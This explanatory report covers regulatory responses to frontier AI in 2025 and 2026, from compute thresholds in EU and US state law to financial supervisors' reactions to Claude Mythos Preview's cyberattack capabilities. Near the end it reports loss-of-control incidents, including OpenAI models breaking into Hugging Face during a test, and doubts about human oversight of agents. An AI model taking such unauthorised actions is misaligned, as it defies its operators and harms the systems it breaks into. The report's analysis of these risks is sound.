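# Regulatory responses to frontier AI in 2025 and 2026: governments, standards bodies and industry

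## What frontier AI is and what regulators can do about it

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The same model can draft a contract, explain a medical result, write software and work through a long series of tasks on a computer, though nobody built it for any of these jobs in particular. Developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, train and release these models. Far more companies are user firms, such as a bank that runs a model somebody else built.

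In 2025 and 2026, governments, financial supervisors, standards bodies and developers each responded differently to the risks of frontier AI models. They disagreed about who should bear the duties, whether authorities can rely on what developers tell them, and which level of government should decide.

### Drawing the line by computation

"Frontier" is hard to define in law because the models it describes keep changing. Tests of what a model can do come after the developer has paid to train it, and experts disagree about which tests matter. Most laws on frontier AI therefore use a compute threshold, which means they treat a model as frontier if its training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations.

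The case for this measure is mostly practical. A model's errors in predicting text fall predictably as training computation rises, so computation is a reasonable stand-in for ability. It is also easy to quantify and detect, partly because so few companies make the chips, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025). California's legislature had similar reasons when it passed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), reproduced by the legal archive AGORA in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A state department must advise each year on the law's definitions, considering whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, few of which can afford a very large training run. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) describes the measure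 as imperfect but among the best available ways to identify models that deserve a closer look.

Anyone who knows two numbers can estimate where a model falls. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The other is the number of tokens, the word fragments in its training text. For each token, training takes roughly six operations per parameter: two while the model makes its prediction, and four while the training procedure works out how to adjust the parameter. Hence the rule of thumb:

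training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with a trillion parameters (10^12) on 50 trillion tokens (5 × 10^13) takes 3 × 10^26 operations, which is above both the EU's threshold of 10^25 and the American state laws' threshold of 10^26. A model with a tenth of the parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10^24, just under the European threshold and far under the American one. The rule also matches a real example. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* lists a small reference model from the European Commission, the EU's executive, with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10^22 operations.

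| Parameters | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (US states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^9 | 3.3 × 10^12 | 7.5 × 10^22 | No | No |
| 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| 4 × 10^11 | 2 × 10^13 | 4.8 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| 10^12 | 5 × 10^13 | 3 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |

The third row is the interesting one. A model of that size carries extra duties in Europe and none under the American state laws.

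The thresholds also differ in whether they allow exceptions. In the EU, a model that crosses 10^25 is presumed to pose systemic risk, the AI Act's category for the most capable models. Under *Article 51* (European Commission, consolidated text), the Commission can also place a model below the threshold in that category because of its capabilities or impact. A developer whose model is above the threshold can rebut the presumption by showing that the model does not match the most advanced ones, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. California's threshold is part of a fixed definition and allows neither kind of exception, although companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have heavier duties than the rest. New York and Illinois followed California's definitions closely, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

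### What a threshold misses

Both thresholds are becoming outdated. The EU's dates from 2023. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models would pass it within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. The Act obliges the Commission to amend the threshold when the state of the art requires it, but at the end of July 2026 the text still had 10^25. So far, only a handful of models exceed the American threshold of 10^26, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, which cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. By then the threshold would no longer serve its purpose of identifying the few most capable models.

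A bigger difficulty is that a capable model can stay below the threshold, which counts only the operations used in training. A user can get better results from a finished model than a single quick answer would give by letting it reason for longer, or by having it attempt a problem many times and keeping the best result. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the illustration of an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass, but may take only 10^24 in a model that uses more computation when answering. Developers can also fine-tune a smaller existing model (train it further on a narrower set of material), reuse components of other models, or compress a large model's abilities into a small one. A modest model can also become a strong agent inside a good harness, meaning the tools, data, permissions, controls and human checks around it.

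Some of these gaps have partial fixes. SB 53 counts the operations used in a developer's later fine-tuning along with those of the original training run, and the Commission can designate smaller models to cover such cases. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a combined measure, a weighted sum of the logarithms of the computation used to train a model and the computation used to run it. This would probably track ability more closely, but it would be much less convenient, because a developer cannot know before training how much computation its customers will use. Even the training figure can be imprecise, since companies do not always disclose or track it exactly. It is hard to dispute Ansari's conclusion that thresholds are a useful first filter but are not enough on their own.

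### Developers and user firms

Suppose a bank connects its customer-service software to a frontier model over the internet but has not trained any model itself. *CA's SB 53, EU AI Act are both governance frameworks*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, finds it very unlikely that SB 53 would apply to such a firm, even if the firm later fine-tuned the model.

EU law calls the developer a "provider", meaning a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. It calls the bank a "deployer". A firm that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, and the European Commission sets the threshold at more than one third of the original training computation. For the trillion-parameter model above, one third is 10^26 operations, about eleven times the computation used to train the model in the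 table's second row, so no bank will cross the threshold by accident.

Legislators could regulate more than developers, as California once tried to do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which put duties only on developers, with California's earlier SB 1047. That bill would also have bound auditors and the companies that supply computing power.

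Neither label describes a company that avoids AI altogether but is attacked by someone who uses it. For a financial supervisor, this may be the most important exposure, and it doesn't depend on who trained or bought a model.

### The tools, by legal force

Legislation is the strongest tool because it can create new duties, attach penalties to them and reach companies that no regulator supervised before. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that in the American states with frontier laws, only the attorney general can enforce them. Members of the public therefore cannot sue under these laws.

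Regulators can also use supervision under existing rules. A bank supervisor can already question, inspect and penalise the firms it oversees, and it can apply these powers to a new danger without waiting for a legislature. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Bank of England and the Treasury did this in a joint statement on frontier AI and cyber resilience. They told firms to find and fix security weaknesses faster and at scale, and tied this to rules on operational resilience, a firm's ability to keep important services running through disruption. According to a footnote, the statement introduces no new expectations. Supervision is limited by the regulatory perimeter, the boundary around the activities that a regulator may supervise. The FCA's perimeter includes banks but generally not companies that only train models.

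Guidance explains how an authority interprets the rules. It is not binding, but it can still matter a great deal. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission will enforce the Act according to the interpretation in its guidelines on general-purpose models. A developer that ignores those guidelines risks enforcement action that it would have to defeat in court.

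A technical standard is a detailed specification, usually written by an expert committee, that companies can choose to follow. Once the EU officially cites a harmonised standard, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

Voluntary commitments, such as the safety promises that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, are the least binding option. Nobody can fine a company for breaking one, but legislators can later turn it into a legal requirement. California's legislature observed that the major developers already published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they do if they find them. SB 53 then required large developers to write, publish and follow such a framework. Developers still largely choose what their framework says, but breaking it now violates state law.

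### The position in January 2025

Few of these measures were in force at the start of 2025. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had introduced the first working compute threshold, requiring developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations to the federal government. President Trump revoked it on taking office, as *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* recounts. He could do so without Congress because it was an executive order, not a statute. The EU had adopted its AI Act in June 2024, but the duties for developers of general-purpose models were to start only on 2 August 2025. California's governor had vetoed Senate Bill 1047, and the bill that became SB 53 was introduced on 7 January 2025. At that point, American and European developers were held mainly to their own published commitments.

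### Claude Mythos and the turn to cyberattack

The laws that followed treated cyberattack as one danger among several. SB 53, for example, lists it alongside a model's escape from human control and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In April 2026, a single model made cyberattack officials' main concern.

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which its *System Card* (2026) calls the company's most capable model to date. Anthropic did not plan a general release because the model was so skilled at finding flaws in software and writing exploits, the code that turns a flaw into a break-in. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares it with an earlier Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.6, at exploiting known flaws in the Firefox browser. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several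 hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. At a user's direction, Mythos Preview also found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find such a flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this; the skill came with general gains in coding and reasoning.

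The company was reporting results about its own product, and outsiders could check few of them at the time. More than 99% of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They published cryptographic fingerprints of some findings so that readers could later confirm that the evidence existed in April.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had completed any exercise at that level before April 2025. The institute also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed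 an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network was an easy target, with no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the AI Security Institute concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. The model failed a second simulation, built around industrial equipment. However, the institute capped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and performance was still improving at the cap. Training-compute thresholds miss this effect, because the same trained model was more dangerous when the tester used more compute to run it.

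The results were soon out of date. Shah's *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026) reported that by mid-May a newer version had finished the first simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and the second in 3 of 10. The institute had estimated in November 2025 that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reported that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then improved much faster than the February estimate implied, though one jump is not enough to establish a trend.

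Anthropic gave early access to the model to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. JPMorganChase is the only bank among the launch partners named in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). As far as the public list shows, most other banks had to prepare for the model without being able to try it.

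Financial authorities reacted first. On the day of the announcement, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called Wall Street leaders to the Treasury, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). The Bank of Canada met the country's major lenders that Friday, 10 April, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). By 12 April the Bank of England, the FCA and the UK Treasury were in urgent talks with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, according to a Financial Times report carried by CNA in *UK financial regulators rush to assess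 risks of Anthropic’s latest AI model*.

British ministers then warned businesses in an open letter of 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), that serious attacks had long depended on a few highly skilled criminals and that AI was changing this. A week later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to operators of essential services. It described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting flaws than earlier models, which was milder than Anthropic's "watershed moment", but still called for urgent investment in defence. On 22 April a group chaired jointly by the Bank of England and the industry body UK Finance said the financial sector was prepared, in a statement reported in CNA's *UK financial sector prepared for Mythos and others, says BoE co-chaired group*. The statement included no test results to support this, and most of the sector had first heard of the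 model only two weeks earlier.

These authorities used meetings, letters and the rules they already had, rather than a frontier AI statute, and they spoke mostly to the firms that might be attacked. SB 53 was in force, but it requires a developer to publish a report on a new model and gives California no say over the release. The Commission could not issue fines for another four months. On 29 April, Canada's banking regulator emailed the institutions it supervises. It told Reuters, in a reply published by GDN Online, that its focus was how those institutions manage the risks, not the technology itself.

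## The FCA's review of frontier AI and cyber resilience

British authorities took the same approach as Canada's regulator but published much more about it. Between May and November 2026 they issued a joint statement, a review of what firms were doing, an article on defensive tools and detailed draft guidance. All four are for firms that use frontier models or may face attacks involving them, and none puts duties on developers.

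A good argument for this approach is that a flaw a model finds in a bank's payment software stays open until the bank or its supplier fixes it, whatever legal duties the model's developer has. The attacker may also be using a model from a country with no frontier AI law, or a downloadable model that its developer can no longer withdraw. A bank that can keep intruders out, detect those who get in and restore its services is better protected in all these cases, and against criminals who use no AI.

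Supervisors can also act quickly. The joint statement came 38 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, while SB 53 took almost nine months from introduction to the governor's signature. LBC's *Financial regulators clarify cyber resilience expectations as threats grow* quotes the FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, as saying in November, "Our response shouldn't always be more rules." He said firms had asked for clarity about what good cyber resilience looks like.

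### The FCA and its operational resilience rules

The FCA regulates the conduct of British financial firms, including banks, insurers, payment companies and investment managers. It shares supervision of banks and insurers with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England. The PRA focuses mainly on whether firms are financially sound, while the FCA focuses mainly on harm to consumers and the integrity of markets.

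The operational resilience rules assume that disruption will happen. A firm must identify its important business services, those whose failure could cause intolerable harm to customers or the market. For each, it sets an impact tolerance, the most disruption it could accept, usually expressed as a length of time. It then maps the people, systems and suppliers behind the service and tests whether it could stay within the tolerance in a severe but plausible scenario. For instance, a bank might decide that customers can go without card payments for at most four hours, then test whether it could restore them in that time after losing its main data centre.

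Boards must approve the tolerances and the firm's written self-assessment, as A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026) explains. Senior managers also have a personal duty to take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they run.

These rules apply whatever caused the disruption, so the FCA could use them for AI-assisted attacks without amending them. But many of the smaller firms that the FCA regulates fall outside them. New incident-reporting rules, which start on 18 March 2027, will not cover near misses, according to Mondaq's *Operational Resilience*. The FCA may therefore never hear about a dangerous flaw that a bank finds with an AI model and fixes in time.

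### The joint statement of May 2026

The FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury began their statement of 15 May by claiming that current frontier models already exceed what a skilled practitioner could achieve in cyber operations, at higher speed, greater scale and lower cost. They cited no tests. The AI Security Institute's April results support the claim only for particular hacking exercises and for weakly defended networks.

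The advice covered five areas, starting with governance. The authorities told firms to ensure that boards understand frontier AI well enough to set strategy, and to consider whether they have suitable insurance. They also wanted spending decisions to reflect the danger from old systems that vendors no longer support. Vendors will not fix new flaws in these systems, so a firm has to replace the system, isolate it or live with the flaw. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, had raised this problem two weeks earlier when it warned of a coming wave of patches. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, blamed an industry that had prioritised short-term gains, according to Computer Weekly's *UK’s NCSC warns of ‘wave of patches’*. The Record reported the agency's warning that some old technology may no longer be viable if nobody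 can secure it.

The authorities suggested using automation, where appropriate, to fix vulnerabilities faster. Speed matters partly because a published fix also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the software before and after the fix. A&O Shearman's lawyers write that frontier models help attackers turn a new patch into a working exploit within hours, leaving every firm that has not yet installed the patch exposed.

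On 4 June the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which had called the sector prepared in April, published guidance indicating that firms may need to fix flaws in days rather than weeks, according to A&O Shearman's *CMORG guidance on frontier AI and cyber resilience* (2026). Financial Institutions News' *Operational resilience group publishes frontier AI guidance* (2026) notes that the guidance mostly consolidates what industry and public authorities had already written. It is therefore not separate evidence that firms can fix flaws within days. The Bank of England warned in July that more frequent software updates carry a risk of disruption, according to Cyprus Mail's *BoE warns of financial risks from AI-related tech bets* (2026). Careless patching, like failing to patch, can therefore cause a firm to exceed its impact tolerance.

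The advice on third parties covered suppliers and open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. A firm cannot fix a flaw in a component it does not know it has, so it needs an accurate inventory. In *Preparing for Mythos and Enhanced AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Maddox, Lee and Hirst also advised firms to revisit their contracts and strengthen suppliers' obligations to report flaws and incidents.

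The authorities recommended familiar protective measures: controlling access, securing networks and protecting data, so that an attacker's model can reach less. They also suggested automated and AI-enabled defences, since human defenders may be too slow to counter an automated attack.

The advice on recovery pointed firms to practices that the regulators had published in October 2025. According to Regulation Tomorrow (2025), these practices came mainly from large, complex firms, and the most mature of those firms measured the damage from an attack by value and volume as well as by time. The Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, went further in October 2026. She said it was no longer enough to assume attackers would fail, and called for "bare metal" recovery options for core services. CNA's *Banks need 'bare metal' recovery in face of AI risks* describes these as systems that are entirely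 independent of a bank's main technology and can take over from it.

### What firms told the FCA

On 2 September the FCA published its review of how firms were using, testing and preparing for frontier models with cyber capabilities. The firms were mostly using the models to find flaws in their own systems before anyone else did, whereas the May statement had focused mostly on how attackers could use them.

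The FCA grouped what it heard into five themes. Firms were finding flaws faster than they could fix them. The main obstacle was a lack of organisational readiness, which includes clear ownership of risks and enough engineers to fix flaws. Firms' results depended more on the harness around a model than on which model they used. Basic security mattered more than before, and people still had to judge which findings deserved action.

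Some firms had begun with small, targeted trials to see where their processes would break. Firms said that without a good harness, a model asked to find security flaws in source code can return many findings that are technically possible but hard to check or act on. The Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026), a companion article published on the same day, describes a harness that firms can build to deal with this. The harness controls which code and system information the model receives. Specialised AI agents look for different kinds of flaw and check one another's findings. Human experts review the remaining findings, and the harness sends the confirmed flaws to the engineers who can fix them.

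Deciding how much to let the model see is difficult. It works better with the source code, an inventory of systems and details of the security controls, but a thief would most want that same information. Firms can withhold their most sensitive code from the model. They are also exploring isolated test environments, because a model connected to live systems could disrupt those systems.

Firms must also choose between buying a harness and building one. A vendor's harness may fit its own model closely but be hard to inspect or adapt, while an in-house one is more flexible but needs more engineers to maintain. The Bank suggests a layer of software that sends each task to the most suitable tool, which also makes it easier to change suppliers.

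Firms told the FCA that the harness mattered more than the model, whereas the Bank wrote that the benefits "may depend as much on harness design" as on the model. The Bank's view is easier to defend, because Mythos Preview's huge lead over Opus 4.6 in Anthropic's Firefox comparison suggests that the choice of model can matter a great deal for technical work such as writing exploits. The firms' view is more convincing for the work that follows, because a better model does not give a bank more people to install patches.

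### The wave of vulnerabilities

Firms said that even after experts had dismissed a substantial share of a model's findings, the genuine flaws could overwhelm the teams that had to fix them. The following example shows how, using invented numbers rather than FCA data.

A model reports 2,000 findings a month. Reviewers dismiss 70% of them, which leaves 600 genuine flaws. The firm can fix 250 a month, so it falls 350 further behind each month.

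| End of month | Genuine flaws found | Flaws fixed | Backlog | Months to clear the backlog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 250 | 350 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 1,800 | 750 | 1,050 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 3,600 | 1,500 | 2,100 | 8.4 |
| 12 | 7,200 | 3,000 | 4,200 | 16.8 |

After six months, a newly queued flaw waits more than eight months for a fix, while CMORG is talking about days. Better filtering will not help, because the 600 findings are genuine. A more capable model could make the queue longer. If it reported 4,000 findings a month and reviewers dismissed the same share, the backlog would grow by 950 a month. Reviewing 2,000 findings a month at half an hour each also takes 1,000 hours of expert work.

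The flaws existed before the model found them, so knowing about them does not make the firm less secure, provided it keeps the list safe. New findings may also slow once the model has worked through the old code, which is why people call it a wave. But the firm has to either more than double its repair capacity or choose very well which flaws to fix first.

Many firms decide which flaws to fix first by severity rating, often a score out of ten given to each flaw separately. But an attacker can combine flaws, which the FCA calls vulnerability chaining. For example, a bank's public website might reveal staff usernames, an internal login page might allow unlimited password guesses, and an old account might have more access to the payment system than it needs. Each flaw might get a low or middling score and go unfixed for months, even though together they give an attacker a route from the public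 internet to the payment system.

People struggle to check for this by hand. The 600 flaws from a single month of the illustration make 179,700 possible pairs and almost 36 million possible groups of three. Nearly all of these are useless to an attacker, but a model can search for the few that aren't. Several firms told the FCA that they now pay more attention to the disruption an attack path could cause than to the ratings of individual flaws. They consider how easy a flaw is to exploit, what the attacker would need first, which controls stand in the way and which business services depend on the system. This fits the operational resilience rules, which already require firms to know what supports each important service. It can also save work, since fixing one flaw may break the whole chain. The FCA does not explain how to weigh these factors against each other, which would be the hard part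 for a small firm.

### Suppliers and the questions for firms

A bank has to make its own repairs and also wait for its suppliers to make theirs. More than 40% of the cyber incidents that firms reported to the FCA in 2025 involved a third party, according to City AM's *FCA tightens cyber reporting rules as UK firms face rising risk*. The Bank of England's article notes that some suppliers have fewer engineers than the firms they serve, so their backlogs could be worse. UK Finance, summarising the Bank's July report on financial stability, says that a compromise at a shared provider could disrupt several firms at once.

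Some firms told the FCA that they were asking suppliers whether they use AI to look for flaws, how they check the results and how quickly they can fix them. A case described by A&O Shearman's lawyers suggests that asking may not be enough. A senior manager relied on a supplier's confirmations that were partly statements of intent, and the PRA found that the manager had not taken reasonable steps.

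The FCA put twelve questions to firms. Several are about responsibility and judgement, including who owns decisions about using frontier AI for cyber security and whether the firm can tell a plausible finding from one that an attacker could exploit. Others are about capacity, including where repairs are likely to get stuck and whether the firm can make urgent changes safely. The FCA also wanted to know whether firms had asked key suppliers how they were preparing, and whether firms were sharing intelligence with the rest of the sector. It listed further reading from the NCSC, CMORG and the G7's cyber experts.

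A firm that kept the figures in the table above could answer the question about bottlenecks precisely, but the FCA did not ask for figures or tell firms to send in their answers.

### How strong the evidence is

The review is weak evidence. The FCA refers to "several firms" without giving the number or explaining how it chose them. The review also includes no data on how many flaws the models found, what share were genuine or how long repairs took.

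The review is also a summary of what firms told their own regulator, and they had an obvious reason to emphasise the good governance and human oversight that regulators value. Firms that had already tried frontier models on their own systems probably had more money and engineers than most, yet the FCA offered the lessons particularly to small and medium-sized firms. The Bank heard similar things through its Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum, but possibly from some of the same firms.

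Some of the themes have better evidence. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected frontier AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risk within two years, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *UK Regulators Sharpen Expectations For Firms On Cyber Risk And Resilience* (2026). 64% said that finding and patching flaws was the area of cyber resilience that had gained the most management attention because of frontier AI. These results confirm that firms are worried, but not that they are falling behind.

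A simulation exercise in November came closer to testing readiness. Rathi said in a speech on 1 December that many resilience plans "fell apart when put into practice", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FCA Chief Warns UK Financial Sector Not Ready for Cyber Crisis*. The exercise was about crises in general, but it supports the FCA's view that organisation is the main weakness, whereas there is no comparable support for the claim that the harness matters more than the model.

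### Whether the FCA created new expectations

The FCA wrote under the heading "What we expect from firms" that its review "does not introduce new rules, guidance or regulatory expectations". The heading and the sentence are compatible if read literally, because the text there only encourages firms to learn from others, consider the findings and prepare. The May statement had a similar tension between its footnote and its main text, which stated that firms "need to take action".

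Most lawyers accepted the disclaimers and told clients to act anyway. Baker McKenzie (2026) called the May statement "a clear supervisory signal" about how the FCA expects firms to apply existing rules. Hopkins (2026), in *Frontier AI and cyber resilience*, thought it was more about recalibrating firms' existing approaches than imposing new requirements. Ropes & Gray (2026) advised firms to have evidence of how their AI governance works in practice. After the September review, Linklaters told clients that publications like this preview the questions supervisors are likely to ask. A compliance manager quoted in TLT's *Frontier AI and cyber resilience* warned that firms which ignored those questions could be caught out "when supervisory expectations harden".

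The law firms were right to treat the review as important, although they sell compliance advice and so have a reason to make such documents sound important. On 19 November, eleven weeks after the review, the FCA, the PRA and the Bank proposed joint guidance on cyber resilience, with comments open until 26 February 2027. Like the review, the guidance would not add rules, but the regulators say they intend to use it when they supervise firms and enforce existing rules, according to A&O Shearman. Boards would be expected to see figures on their firms' backlogs of unpatched flaws, which the FCA had not asked for in its September review. The guidance is technology-neutral. The regulators put their advice on AI in a separate paper that sets no expectations, because the technology is changing so fast.

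The FCA cannot fine a firm merely for ignoring the September review. After a serious breach, though, it could ask a senior manager why the firm did nothing about a published warning, and the answer would bear on whether the manager had taken reasonable steps. This gives informal publications real force, yet firms had no chance to challenge the September review through a consultation like the one the regulators held on the November guidance, whose costs they also estimated.

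### What the review leaves out

The review is about cyber security, so it does not cover harm to consumers from a bank's own use of AI, such as bad financial advice or an unfair refusal of credit. The FCA covers AI more broadly in *AI in financial services* (2026), a separate publication on good and poor practice, and in its Mills Review of AI's longer-term effects on retail finance. Parliament's Treasury Committee had criticised the financial authorities in January for waiting to see what happened.

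The review also does not cover what developers should do, including whether they should test models before release, warn banks about new capabilities or give smaller firms early access. A bank can ask a developer that supplies it about these matters, but the FCA cannot require developers outside its regulatory perimeter to answer.

The most surprising omission is loss of control, where a model takes actions its operator did not authorise. In July OpenAI revealed that its models had broken into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. On 4 August the NCSC responded to incidents of this kind by calling for stronger safeguards and continuous oversight, according to UK Defence Journal. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors threats to the financial system, later said the incidents reinforced its calls for firms to prepare, as LBC's *AI hacking incidents heighten risks to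 financial security, Bank of England warns* reported.

The FCA's review, published a month after the NCSC's statement, did not mention the problem, although it described firms that give these models access to their own code and systems. Some of the controls it recommends would help, such as limits on a model's permissions and human approval for risky actions. But Breeden had said in June that having a person check an AI agent's every action was "unlikely to be realistic". Breeden also said that the Bank's existing frameworks "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents", and signalled that AI might need its own rules.

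## How other financial authorities responded

Between April and August 2026, financial authorities in Australia, Singapore, Hong Kong, New York and the EU took a similar approach to Britain's. They told firms to prepare for attacks involving frontier AI, and relied on existing rules. Several saw the danger as an old one that had become faster and more widespread. The authorities differed more in what they did to make sure firms responded.

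### Australia's letters to boards

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) checks that banks, insurers and pension trustees are financially sound. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) oversees markets and licenses financial services firms.

APRA wrote to all the firms it regulates on 30 April. Its letter was mainly about how firms use AI themselves, so it covered more than the FCA's later review of frontier AI and cyber security. APRA (2026) had examined a group of large firms in late 2025 and found that many boards didn't know enough about AI to challenge their managers and relied too much on vendors' presentations. Firms had not adapted their access controls to AI agents. They were also patching too slowly for the new threat, a problem that British firms later described to the FCA.

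APRA proposed no additional requirements "at this stage" and set no deadline. But unlike the FCA in its review, it warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement action where appropriate, against firms that failed to manage AI risks in proportion to their size and complexity.

In ASIC's *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026), sent on 8 May, Commissioner Simone Constant told firms not to wait for "perfect clarity" about the threat from new AI models. This is good advice for most of the measures on ASIC's list, such as removing unnecessary access and rehearsing the response to an attack, which are worthwhile even if the models prove less dangerous than feared. It is less convincing for expensive changes, because a firm needs some idea of the size of the threat to decide how much to spend. ASIC acknowledged that daily patching could make it harder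 to test and govern critical updates.

Constant asked firms to discuss the letter at their boards and risk committees. She wanted directors to see test results and audit findings rather than rely only on assurances. She said the measures were "not new expectations" and cited ASIC's case against FIIG Securities, which a court had already ordered to pay A$2.5 million over cyber security failures.

The two regulators then held nine roundtables in June and July, with more than 600 attendees. In its August summary, APRA (2026) reported growing interest in using AI for defence, but participants acknowledged that this capability was still limited. The regulators also published a checklist for boards.

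### Taskforces and tests in Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, sent an advisory to all financial institutions on 17 April, ten days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. According to Waystone's *MAS Advisory on AI Driven Threats* (2026), MAS expected other developers to release similar models and warned that access might not stay restricted. In May, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, told parliament that MAS had also called in the chief executives of major financial institutions.

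In July, MAS and the Association of Banks in Singapore announced a taskforce that had been meeting since May (MAS and ABS, 2026). Its members include the banks DBS, OCBC and UOB, as well as the stock exchange and payment companies. They plan to share experience, try out defensive AI tools and write guidance. The announcement put no new duties on firms.

On 2 June, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) wrote to all the banks and other deposit-takers it authorises. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026) told them to check whether their own and their suppliers' defences could cope with faster attacks on a larger scale. The HKMA also wanted them to review their plans for recovering from a successful attack, which it thought had become more likely. It told banks that had decided against keeping an extra, secure backup of their data to reconsider.

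The HKMA based this on existing requirements and gave no deadline. On the same day, however, it put into effect a code of practice for banks that Hong Kong designates as operators of critical infrastructure. The code helps these banks meet their existing statutory cyber security duties.

The HKMA is also developing a framework to test how well banks respond to and recover from a breach, and aimed to try it with selected banks in late 2026. Such tests could produce better evidence than letters and questions, as Britain's simulation exercise in November did.

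### The European Central Bank's deadline

The European Central Bank (ECB) directly supervises the euro area's most significant banks. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to their chief executives. In *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), she asked each bank to submit an action plan by 31 October with specific measures, the resources for them, the people responsible and a timetable. The immediate priorities were faster patching, better detection of attacks and checks on suppliers. She also told banks to deal without delay with weaknesses supervisors had already found in inspections and a 2024 stress test.

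Pape points out in *ECB tells banks* that the euro-area subsidiaries of JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley had the same deadline. Banks' plans for fixing their cyber gaps were due by 31 October, and the ECB left each bank to propose its own dates for the work. The article's headline wrongly gives 31 October as the deadline for the fixes themselves.

The legal basis is the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires financial firms to manage technology risks, test their systems and control their dependence on suppliers. Buch's letter did not add to DORA's requirements, but it was harder to ignore than the FCA's questions because every bank had to reply. ECB supervisors will discuss each bank's plan with it and monitor its progress. The ECB will also compare the plans, which should give it more systematic evidence than the FCA got from "several firms", and share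 its conclusions.

Writing plans and answering supervisors takes up the time of the specialists who should be fixing flaws. The Association for Financial Markets in Europe, a trade body, asked the ECB to delay inspections and simulated attacks and to cancel the year's questionnaire on technology risk. The ECB postponed the questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 and said it would consider other adjustments case by case.

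Another drawback is that a collection of banks' plans for fixing their weaknesses would be useful to an attacker. American bank regulators have recognised the general problem of protecting the information they hold, and in July they committed to telling affected banks about any material breach of confidential supervisory information within 72 hours of discovering it, unless the law prevents this (Federal Reserve, 2026).

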